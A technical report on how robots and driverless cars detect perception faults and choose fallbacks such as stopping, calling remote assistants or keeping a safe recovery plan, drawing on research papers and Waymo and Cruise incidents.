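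Moving the robot can help distinguish causes that look alike from its current position. Han, Taheri and colleagues simulated a spacecraft that steers by camera around an asteroid in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025). Its images can go bad because the view is moving too fast, the lens is broken, or the lighting hides the surface. The last two causes resemble the covered camera and the dark kitchen.

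Their program runs six checks on the images, such as counting recognisable points and counting pixels that don't move. When the spacecraft turns, damage to the lens stays in the same place in the image while the asteroid shifts, so the number of stationary pixels rises. Bad lighting removes recognisable points but leaves the motion checks fairly normal. For each turn the spacecraft could make, the program predicts the results of the checks under each fault. It favours turns for which those predictions differ most, with a penalty for straying too far from the planned path. After the turn, it updates the probability wᵢ of each fault by Bayes' rule:

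new wᵢ = wᵢ p(r | u, i) / Σⱼ wⱼ p(r | u, j)

Here u is the turn, r is the set of results, and p(r | u, i) is the probability of those results if fault i is present. For the household robot, the same rule raises p from 0.7 to 0.95 when the 90% reliable test indicates that the lights are off.

Every method Han and colleagues tried, including fixed thresholds, identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds. With mild faults, only the deliberately chosen turns succeeded in all three cases, and random turns did worse. The evidence comes from a single simulated mission, and the method assumes that exactly one fault is present and that engineers listed it in advance. An OOD input is often something nobody listed. Adding a category for unknown faults is easy, but it gives the robot little guidance on what to do.

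The method also looks for turns that separate the causes, whether or not the difference affects the response. The household robot does not need to know whether paper or tape is covering its lens, because it should back out in both cases.

### Comparing actions instead of causes

A robot could skip the diagnosis and try to predict what each available action would achieve. Wen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ForkCast* on a simulated two-armed robot doing five tabletop tasks under the control of a vision-language-action model. In some runs they moved the target object by 4 centimetres partway through, and in others they hid it from the camera behind a thin pillar. To recover, the robot could either move its camera for a better view or plan a new arm movement to the object. Each figure in the table is the share of 30 runs in which the robot completed its task.

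| Response | No disturbance | Object moved | Object hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry on | 53.3% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| Move the camera on a fixed schedule | 36.7% | 10.0% | 23.3% |
| Replan the arm on a fixed schedule | 70.0% | 33.3% | 10.0% |
| Choose by predicted progress (ForkCast) | 76.7% | 33.3% | 26.7% |

Replanning helped a lot when the object had moved, but did slightly worse than no repair when the object was hidden. Moving the camera showed the opposite pattern, and it lowered success when nothing was wrong. Some of these differences are tiny (16.7% against 10.0% is five runs against three), so the table illustrates the argument that a robot can't choose a repair knowing only that something is wrong, but doesn't prove it.

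ForkCast has no failure detector. It uses a world model to predict how the scene would look after carrying on and after each possible repair, scores the predicted progress, and chooses the option with the highest score. This compares the robot's options directly, and the cause of a problem matters only because it affects how each option would turn out. The robot still has to collect evidence by moving its camera around before every decision. The calculation then takes another 1.4 seconds, which is acceptable for tabletop tasks but too slow for many driving situations.

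Wen and colleagues also tested a selector that tried every option in the simulator and kept the one that made the most progress. It completed only 31.7% of the disturbed runs, compared with 30.0% for ForkCast. Choosing better among these options would therefore have helped little on this measure, and the robot mainly lacked better options. *FLARE* (2026) distinguishes errors by the recovery they require. If only the robot's arm is out of place, the robot can retry the action from its new position. Other errors require a separate skill for resetting the scene, so recognizing them helps little if the robot lacks that skill.

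### Designing the alarm and the response together

Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should design the monitor, the decision rule and the fallback as one system. For example, the right alarm threshold depends on what the robot will do when the alarm sounds. Suppose a failure is assigned a loss of 20, and a fallback that always prevents it a loss of 5. The robot should then fall back when the chance of failure is above 25%. If a better fallback has a loss of only 1, the robot should use it whenever the chance is above 5%.

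The fallback also determines what the monitor has to check. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a delivery drone's monitor flags its object detector as unreliable. The drone could land, but it must avoid busy roads, and it may have lost the sensor it would use to see them. Its designers need to know in advance which other source of information the landing will use, and the monitor should check that source too. The consequences of an error also matter, since failing to see a distant bird is less urgent than failing to see a nearby tree.

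They organise the problem as six research questions on three timescales. Two concern decisions in the moment: how to use all of a robot's sensors to foresee a failure, and how to make sound decisions when a learned component is unreliable. Two concern a whole task: how to tell a lasting problem, such as nightfall, from an occasional error, and how to avoid unfamiliar conditions, for example by flying gently where the robot has little data. The last two concern the months after deployment, when engineers must decide which recordings to keep and how to retrain on them.

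Designing a monitor and its fallback together makes the monitor harder to reuse. A general-purpose detector can go into many robots, but a monitor built around one fallback has to be revised whenever that fallback changes. Antonante and colleagues kept the response out of their monitor because the right response depends on the failure and the system. A sensible compromise would be to keep the monitor and the fallbacks separate but agree on what information passes between them. The monitor would report likely causes and which sensors still work, and each fallback would come with a description of which sensors and how much time it needs.

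Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have debated a similar problem called "model splintering", in which a goal that made sense in one picture of the world becomes ambiguous in a new one. One participant wanted to distinguish a system that meets strange inputs from one that changes its own concepts, because preventing each requires different measures. They conceded that the remedies might be much alike once the trouble has started, such as switching the agent off. The reply was that the more interesting remedies are those the agent can carry out itself while still running, and that detection should be a matter of degree and part of working out what to do.

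The suggestions in that debate were familiar ones, such as slowing down, asking a supervisor or avoiding the unfamiliar situation. But the debate also raised uncertainty about the task itself, which sensor checks leave out. Suppose the household robot's job is to wash used cups, and it finds one full of paintbrushes. Its sensors work and it sees the cup clearly, but it doesn't know whether to wash it. Asking the owner will settle the matter if the owner has a view on such cups, but if the owner has never thought about it and has no settled preference, the answer may not help much with the next odd cup.

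### Would a cautious default make diagnosis unnecessary?

If one cautious response is acceptable whatever the cause, the robot can use it at every alarm and leave the diagnosis to a technician. The kitchen example partly supports this, since a robot that always backs out never incurs the loss of 20.

The objection is stronger when a mistake could do more harm. Suppose reaching with a covered camera carried a penalty of 200, because the arm might injure someone. The 90% reliable test would then be useless, because even after a result of "lights off", the penalty for reaching would be about 10 on average, and the robot should back out whatever the result. The test would have to be right more than 95% of the time to change the decision.

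However, a default is cautious only for the causes its designer considered. The example favours the default by assuming that backing out carries a penalty of 5 whatever the cause. Suppose an electrical fault has blanked the camera and corrupted the wheel counts, and there is a staircase behind the robot. The penalty for backing out might then be 50, and the robot should stay where it is.

The objection holds only if the robot has a response that it can start from any state in which an alarm might sound and finish in the time left. That response must be acceptably safe under every plausible cause and must not rely on anything the fault may have disabled. Alarms must also be rare enough that people tolerate the abandoned tasks. In the original example, diagnosis saves 2.8 per alarm, which hardly matters if alarms occur once a year but adds up if they occur several times a day. Diagnosis would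 have no value for choosing an action only if the default were the best action under every cause.

A small robot vacuum on a flat floor may come close to meeting these conditions just by stopping. The delivery drone can't do this, because it can't stay in the air indefinitely and has to know what is below it before it lands.

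## Is stopping or calling a person a safe default?

A robot vacuum that stops on a flat floor usually does no harm beyond leaving the carpet dirty. A driverless car is much larger, but it also typically stops, contacts a remote worker, or does both when it meets something its software can't handle. Companies now run thousands of these cars on public streets, where regulators and journalists record what happens when they stop, so the cars test this default more severely than a laboratory robot can.

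### The case for stopping and asking

A robot that is standing still can't drive into anything, and it doesn't need to know what went wrong in order to brake. Stopping is also easy to test, because engineers mainly have to measure how far the robot travels between the first sign of trouble and standstill. If it moves at speed v, takes a time t to raise the alarm and then slows at a rate a, that distance is

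d = vt + v²/(2a)

Suppose the household robot moves at 0.5 metres a second, takes half a second to raise the alarm and brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared. It stops within 38 centimetres. A car travelling at 30 metres a second, with the same delay and hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, needs 90 metres. Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance, so stopping is a much better default for slow machines than for fast ones.

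A person called to help can often make sense of a cause that no engineer listed in advance, such as a street party or a burst water main. If the robot can wait safely, asking has little downside beyond the delay.

### A small robot that braked too late

In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) tested the simplest version of the default, in which an OOD alarm triggers an emergency stop. They used a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a cheap single-board computer. They trained a variational autoencoder on images of clear lanes, so that an obstacle in the lane would count as unfamiliar, and set the alarm threshold at the 80th percentile of scores for familiar images. Then they let the robot drive towards each of four obstacles ten times, starting 70 centimetres away.

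The robot stopped in time in 35 of the 40 runs, with a median gap of 14.5 centimetres. In every run, including the five collisions, at least one image taken before the robot reached the obstacle scored above the detector's threshold. But the computer typically needed about half a second to score an image, and just before the collisions it took between 0.6 and 1.3 seconds, so the alarm came after the robot had hit the obstacle.

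Yuhas and colleagues suggest that a lower threshold or a slower robot would help. When they simulated lower thresholds, the robot stopped further from the obstacle but also stopped more often when there was no immediate danger. At a threshold of zero, the robot would avoid hitting anything by never moving.

Small computers have become faster since 2021, so the success rate is mainly of historical interest. The test also favoured stopping. Every run had an obstacle, so braking was always the right response, and no other vehicle was following the robot or needed the lane.

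### What driving standards mean by a safe stop

In driving automation, the state a fallback ends in is usually called a minimal risk condition. The engineering standard SAE J3016 defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At level 3 of the standard's automation levels, a person in the car must be ready to take over. At level 4, which covers today's robotaxis, the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. It may stop in its current lane or leave traffic first.

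J3016 only defines terms, so binding requirements come from governments. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a driver sits ready to take over. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must start a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and is meant to slow at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 kilometres an hour, the top speed under the amended regulation, a car would cover about 360 metres in those 10 seconds and another 163 while braking at that rate. The European Union's 2022 regulation for fully automated vehicles also defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

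Both definitions are about crashes. A car that blocks the only open lane can meet them, provided that nobody is likely to hit it.

Tesla and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have planned for cars that stop in bad places. Tesla told a US Senate inquiry that its remote staff can drive a stuck car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets a trained worker prompt a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour. In a February 2026 letter to the same inquiry, Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

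### A stop that required more driving

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at roughly 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

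Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the car's software had detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. It was programmed to clear the lane after a side impact. Cruise then recalled 950 cars, and its filing described the fault as pulling over when the car should have stayed where it was.

Pulling over is often the better way to reach a minimal risk condition, since a car at the kerb is less likely to be hit than one in a traffic lane. But pulling over is still driving, and it depends on the car's information about what is around and beneath it, which is less reliable after a crash. A rule to stay put after every collision would have prevented the dragging, but it would also leave cars standing in traffic after minor bumps. Choosing between pulling over and staying put requires diagnosing the situation, which a default response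 is supposed to make unnecessary.

### One cause, many stopped cars

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the resulting delays added to the congestion.

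Those requests are good evidence that the cars had recognised the problem, but the trouble came from their response to it. Fortune (2025) reported, based on videos posted online, that some cars put on their hazard lights and stopped without crossing, while others stopped in the middle of the intersection and drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

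Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and said they had worked in smaller outages. Its remedy was to send the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively, stopping and asking for confirmation less often.

The evidence from 4 July 2026 is harder to interpret. After a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a park at the bridge's southern end. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some stood idle for so long that crews had to tow them. According to Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026), several had run out of battery and one resident sat in traffic for two hours. Waymo blamed extreme congestion, which also trapped ordinary drivers,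 and no public account shows that the cars' software recognised anything unusual. At least two Waymo cars also drove over lit fireworks, and one empty car caught fire. ABC7 reported no injuries from the firework incidents.

The flat batteries do show a weakness in the default. A stopped car is stable only while it has power, and a car that only needed advice can run out of power if it waits too long, and then need a tow truck.

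On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded several San Francisco streets. A Waymo car on Oak Street stopped in one of the few lanes still usable, in front of water spouting from a manhole, and made the traffic jam worse. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, also describes a passenger who spent an hour and a half crossing the city in a Waymo that pulled over about ten times when it reached flooded streets. The repeated stops suggest that the car was reacting to the water, although Waymo hasn't published what its software detected.

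Stopping was a defensible choice for a car facing water of unknown depth. Flooding in one part of the city reportedly reached about three feet, and firefighters rescued two people from stranded cars elsewhere. Stopping mostly inconvenienced other road users. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several of the robotaxis caused traffic jams. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 that morning. It told critics that it had tracked the storm in advance and had already reduced the number of cars on the road (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*).

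### When the car keeps going

A default response is useful only if something triggers it. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway driving in its other cities too.

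*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The recall covers all 4,488 cars. Waymo had issued an earlier recall after cars drove past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

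No public account shows whether the cars' software failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and responded wrongly. Either way, the cars kept driving, so a well-designed stop would have made no difference. An alarm alone would not have solved the problem either, because a car that stops abruptly in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops inside a closure may block workers and their vehicles.

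A second recall, filed on the same day, concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. A robot that stops must also judge when to start again, and if it can no longer see the reason it stopped, it can easily conclude that the reason is gone. Waymo had finished updating its cars for this fault by 6 November.

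### What a remote person can add

When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, its software sends a question to a remote worker. The worker sends back information or a suggested path, and the software decides whether to use it. Remote workers don't watch the cars continuously or steer them. Waymo's letter to the Senate inquiry gives the average time from question to answer as "a matter of seconds", during which the software decides whether the car keeps driving or waits.

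Much of the public criticism concerns transmission delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that companies' average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 at one company. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has set a delay limit for remote advice.

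For advice, the time a person takes to look and answer matters much more. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 7.5 metres in 250 milliseconds but 150 metres in five seconds. No remote worker can prevent a collision on that timescale, and Waymo doesn't ask them to. A call for help is therefore suitable only when the car can stay safe until the answer arrives, so the car still needs a safe fallback.

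The person may also see too little or make a mistake. In January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a prompt asking whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the worker answered no. Because of that answer, the car illegally passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

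Senator Markey's office suggested that a slow connection or a worker without an American driving licence might have contributed. The worker was in Michigan, so neither distance from the United States nor the use of overseas staff explains the mistake. The incident casts more doubt on the assurance, given by every company in the inquiry, that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can do that when its own sensors contradict the advice, such as when they detect a cyclist in the suggested path. It is much less able to reject a wrong answer to the question it sent, because it sent the question when it had no reliable answer of its own.

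### How a queue forms

Suppose 20 people assist 800 robotaxis, and each request takes one person half a minute. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary evening, each car drives an average of 40 minutes between requests, so about 20 requests arrive each minute and hardly any have to wait.

Then the power fails, and each car needs an answer after every 10 minutes of driving. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 80 requests a minute, twice as many as the team can handle. The queue grows until so many cars are standing still that the rest send only 40 a minute. From then on, the fleet completes 40 rounds of driving and asking each minute, so the average round takes

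800 / 40 = 20 minutes

Driving takes 10 of those minutes and the answer takes half a minute, so the average wait is 9.5 minutes. At any moment, 400 cars, half the fleet, are stopped in the street, even though each has correctly recognised a dark traffic light and each answer takes only 30 seconds.

Doubling the team to 40 would cut the average wait to well under a minute, but three-quarters of the team would be idle on an ordinary evening. Halving the number of requests would also bring the wait below a minute without extra staff, which helps explain why Waymo chose to have its cars request help less often.

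The arithmetic doesn't account for stopped cars blocking each other. After the power cut, Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive may then clear a car to move while the car in front of it is still waiting for an answer. Someone has to treat the cars as a group to clear the jam.

Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicles, said of the July gridlock that if 100 cars get stuck at once, a few dozen assistants can't free them all at the same time. He added that a car without a connection can't get help at all, and many people in the area had lost mobile service that night. The same event can therefore leave more cars needing help and prevent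 them from getting it.

Waymo says its cars need less help than the ratio suggests. Its software resolves the vast majority of requests before a worker replies, and the number of requests per mile has been falling. But all seven companies in the Senate inquiry refused to disclose how often their cars need assistance, so outsiders can't tell how close any of them is to being overwhelmed.

### Waymo's safety record

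Waymo reports that its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers in the same areas. In September 2026 the company put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%. These figures suggest that the incidents above are not typical of the cars' driving. Federal agencies are still investigating some cases, including one in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in January 2026.

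The safety record doesn't measure the obstruction that people complain about, because a stopped car that closes a lane for an hour appears in crash statistics only if someone is hurt. Stopping readily could even reduce crashes while blocking more streets. The statistics also cover all of a car's driving, most of which is routine, so they are weak evidence of how safe its fallbacks are.

### When stopping is safe

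For a robot whose monitor has raised an alarm, stopping is a safe default if five conditions hold:

- The robot can come to rest before it reaches the hazard, even when its detector is at its slowest.
- Any movement needed to reach the stopping place relies only on information that the robot can still trust.
- The place remains safe for as long as the robot may have to wait, and other people can get past.
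- A single cause won't stop more robots than the available people can restart in a tolerable time.
- The robot, or someone it can still reach, can tell when it is safe to move again.

The household robot in the dark kitchen meets most of these requirements. It can brake within 38 centimetres and wait until morning, and its owner has only one robot to deal with. But someone walking in could trip over it, so even this slow robot should stop beside a wall rather than in the doorway. A robotaxi on a freeway may have neither the time to stop nor a safe place to wait.

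Fleet operators can also stop robots before any alarm. On 23 November 2026, five days after the floods, Waymo paused its rides in the Bay Area because forecasters expected more storms over Thanksgiving, as ABC News reported in *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). A car parked in a depot doesn't block anyone or need advice. But nobody gets a ride during the pause, and the method works only for trouble that someone can forecast.

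## How can a robot keep a safe way out open before the alarm sounds?

Waymo could park its cars ahead of the Thanksgiving storms because forecasters had predicted them. When nobody forecasts the trouble, a robot needs an escape ready in advance, because when the alarm sounds it may have already lost the sensor it would use to plan one. To keep an escape available, it can limit itself in ordinary conditions to actions that would still let it reach safety afterwards.

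### A simple controller behind a complex one

In the basic arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simple controller that engineers have proved safe when the machine nears an unsafe state. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) sums up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with two programs that sort a list, a fast one that nobody has managed to verify and a slow one that has been proven correct. The fast program has a time limit and can reorder the items but not change them. A checker then tests whether the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the output is always correct and usually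 quick.

A motor command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no agreed right answer. Sha proposes checking the state that the command would lead to, and allowing the command if the simple controller could still keep the machine stable from there. The Boeing 777 airliner has a complex flight controller designed for it, and a secondary one based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The complex controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

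*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine within its safety limits from that state onward. The monitor has to switch to that controller slightly before the machine reaches the edge of the recoverable states. The margin depends on how far the state can change in one time step.

A system of this kind rescued an F-16 pilot in May 2016. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the pilot, a student, passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The backup software detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The software only had to check whether the aircraft could still pull out in time,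 not whether the pilot was behaving unusually.

Aviation now has a standard for such systems, ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It covers aircraft, mainly drones, whose software is too complex to certify by the usual methods. Its term for the approach is run-time assurance, and its term for the backup is recovery function, although a backup that ends the flight is a fallback as this report uses the word.

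Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, explain that designers list the conditions in which the complex software is meant to operate, such as a range of speeds. For each condition, the standard requires a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, designers must build it or forbid the aircraft to operate under that condition. The standard lets a person act as the backup, but only if the aircraft stays safe until that person reacts.

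### Checking each action against the way out

A safety filter is a program that sits between the nominal controller and the motors. It lets an action through if the robot could still avoid harm afterwards, and otherwise replaces the action or changes it as little as possible.

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the check with a car heading for a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. If the car can brake at a rate a and the wall is a distance d away, it is safe only while its speed v satisfies

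v ≤ √(2ad)

If a vehicle can brake at 6 metres per second squared and is 12 metres from a wall, the fastest it can go and still stop in time is 12 metres per second. Below that speed the filter does not restrict the driver, and at that speed it applies the brakes.

Few machines allow such a simple formula. The filter can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the state the next action would lead to, and check that the machine stays safe and ends up somewhere it can remain. For example, a car can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a check of this kind, which assumes that the complex controller runs for one more interval and the safety controller then takes over permanently. The complex controller may run for that interval only if this sequence cannot reach a forbidden state.

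The backup doesn't have to be simple if the robot checks it while operating. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that such checks can replace an advance proof that the backup is safe. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

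All these filters require the machine's state as an input. The speed limit, for example, depends on the car's distance from the wall. If a network estimates that distance from camera images, an unfamiliar scene can cause errors in the filter and the controller at the same time. Standard safety filters therefore don't cover the situation an OOD alarm is meant to detect.

### Where can a robot stay safe without its camera?

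*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a method for robots that lose part of their information when a neural network fails. In model predictive control (MPC), a robot plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again.

The designers first establish what the robot could still measure after a failure. They call this the fallback measurement and write it as y = g(x), where x is the robot's full state and g picks out the part that the remaining sensors report. In their example, a delivery drone uses a camera to find its position. If the vision network fails, internal sensors still measure the drone's tilt and velocity, but not its position.

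They then look for a safe recovery set, a set of states in which the robot can stay safe indefinitely using only the fallback measurement. A set R of safe states qualifies if some rule π for choosing actions satisfies

f(x, π(g(x)), w) ∈ R for every x in R and every w in W

Here f gives the robot's next state, w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and W contains all the disturbances the designers allow for. If the robot starts anywhere in the set, the rule keeps it in the set for one more step, and therefore for every step after that. Engineers call such a set invariant.

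A drone standing in a field with its motors off meets this condition, but one hovering over the field doesn't, because without a position estimate it could drift into a tree. A moving robot can also meet the condition. In one simulation, a drone lost its vision while landing, and its safe recovery set was all the states above a certain height, where it could stay level and keep climbing into open sky. For the household robot, the set might be every state in which it stands still beside a living-room wall.

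### Two plans with the same first step

The drone must also be able to reach the safe recovery set. If it loses its vision above a busy road, dropping straight down would be worse than flying on. At every time step, Fallback-Safe MPC therefore computes two plans. The nominal plan continues the delivery and relies on the camera. The fallback plan starts from the latest position estimate, uses only the fallback measurement from then on, and ends in the safe recovery set. The planner accepts a pair of plans only if both begin with the same action.

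As the drone approaches the road, for example, its nominal plan is to fly across. Its fallback plan is to fly forward for one more step, then turn back and land on the near verge. The drone takes the step forward that both plans share. If the alarm sounds at the next time step, the drone can't trust its new position estimate, but it doesn't need one, because it has already completed the first step of the fallback plan and can continue with the second. If the two plans had begun with different actions, the drone would now be off the fallback path.

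If no alarm sounds, the drone needs a new pair of plans, and at least one pair is always available. The drone can keep the rest of the old fallback plan and add one step of the rule that holds it in the safe recovery set. Sinha and colleagues use this argument to prove that the robot never violates its safety limits, before or after the alarm, if it had a fallback plan at the start and its position error stayed within an agreed tolerance at every step before the alarm.

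Without a camera, the planner can't predict exactly where a fallback plan will take the drone, so it works out every state the drone could reach, given the wind and the initial position error, and requires every possible final state to lie in the safe recovery set. In the simulation, wind could push the drone sideways at about 0.33 metres a second, and a plan covered 11 steps of 0.15 seconds. Over that time, drift alone could move the drone up to 55 centimetres, so it had to aim for a spot at least that far from the road.

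The simulated drone first kept a landing on the near side available, then slowed down, and switched to a landing on the far side once it found a path there. A comparison drone planned its landing only after its vision failed and came down on the road. In the landing simulation, a second comparison drone made no fallback plan and crashed when its vision failed.

The requirement can also stop a robot from doing its job. If a drone can reach landing spots up to 6 metres away in any direction, it can cross a road 10 metres wide, because one verge or the other is always within 5 metres, but not a road 14 metres wide, because both verges are out of reach from the middle. The planner would keep it on the near side of the wider road even if its camera never failed.

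Designers face a similar trade-off when they choose how large a position error to tolerate. With a larger tolerance, the drone falls back less often but has to keep farther away from everything in ordinary flight.

The alarm must also come no later than the first excessive error, because one time step later the drone would plan its escape from the wrong place. An alarm from the small robot, which took half a second to score each image, would have come more than three of the drone's time steps late. Later planners, designed to wait for a slow language model, keep the escape open for longer.

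### Setting the alarm from recorded faults

The theorem assumes that the alarm sounds in time, which a threshold set on familiar data doesn't guarantee. Sinha and colleagues set their threshold using recorded faults, which are moments when the network's error exceeds the tolerance. This limits missed alarms instead of false ones.

They record runs in which they know the robot's true state. From each run with a fault, they keep only the anomaly score at the first fault. Scores from neighbouring images are nearly the same, so counting them all would overstate the amount of data, whereas first faults from separate runs are independent. The alarm also only has to catch the first fault, because the robot falls back at that point.

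The robot can supply these data without crashing because, during the recorded runs, a program compares the network's output with the true state and starts the fallback as soon as the first fault occurs. A simulator provides the true state, but on a real robot, engineers would need a more accurate way to measure it than the network, at least for the trial runs.

Suppose the recordings contain n faults. For each new image, the monitor counts how many of the recorded fault scores are higher than the current score. If that number is k, it raises an alarm when

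(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 1 − δ

where δ is a setting between 0 and 1, and the monitor breaks ties between scores at random. With 99 recorded faults and δ = 0.04, it raises an alarm unless at least 96 of the recorded scores are higher than the current one. The monitor misses a new fault only if its score takes one of the lowest four of the 100 places in the ranking, which has a probability of 4%.

The general guarantee is slightly looser. When a fault occurs, the probability that the monitor misses it is at most

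δ + 1/(n + 1) + D

D measures how much conditions have changed since the recordings. It is the total variation distance, the largest difference, over all events, between an event's probability under the old conditions and under the new ones. It ranges from 0 to 1. If nothing has changed, D is 0, and the bound in the example is 0.04 + 0.01, or 5%.

To keep the bound at 5% with D at 0, the monitor needs more than 19 recorded faults. With exactly 19, the term 1/(n + 1) is 0.05, so δ must be 0. The alarm condition then becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 1, which is always true, so the alarm sounds at every image and the robot never works. With 20 faults, the monitor stays silent only when the current score is below all 20 recorded scores.

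Collecting 20 faults should take about 60 runs if one run in three produces a fault, but about 20,000 if only one in 1,000 does. Stricter limits also need more data, and a limit of one missed alarm per million faults would take about a million recorded faults. This matters for passenger aircraft, for which Hobbs and colleagues cite a standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

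The guarantee holds even if the anomaly score is poor, but a poor score causes so many false alarms that the robot becomes useless. If the score were unrelated to the faults, the monitor would have to raise an alarm on about 95% of ordinary images to catch 95% of the faults.

### An aircraft on a runway

Sinha and colleagues tested the whole method on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway at 5 metres a second. A network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. They trained it on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. When rain started 20 seconds into a run, the estimates got worse immediately, and without a fallback the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs they showed.

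The aircraft's fallback was to brake to a standstill, using a speed measurement that stayed correct throughout. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line, and the tolerance was 1.3 metres from the true position and 7 degrees from the true direction. The anomaly score was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the same clear mornings.

In a third of the runs, conditions got worse after 13 to 19 seconds. The problem was darkness, rain, snow, motion blur or image noise, and its severity ranged from slight to almost complete loss of visibility. The team calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on another 900.

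The share of missed faults stayed below the bound at every setting. False alarms, meaning fallbacks in runs without a fault, were close to zero even with a bound of 5%. With a bound of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would have left it if they had continued.

Up to a fifth of the stops were therefore unnecessary, even though the monitor raised almost no false alarms by the team's definition. The network can exceed its error tolerance without sending the aircraft off the runway, just as a robot can succeed on an unfamiliar input. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest tuning the monitor to predict failures of the whole system.

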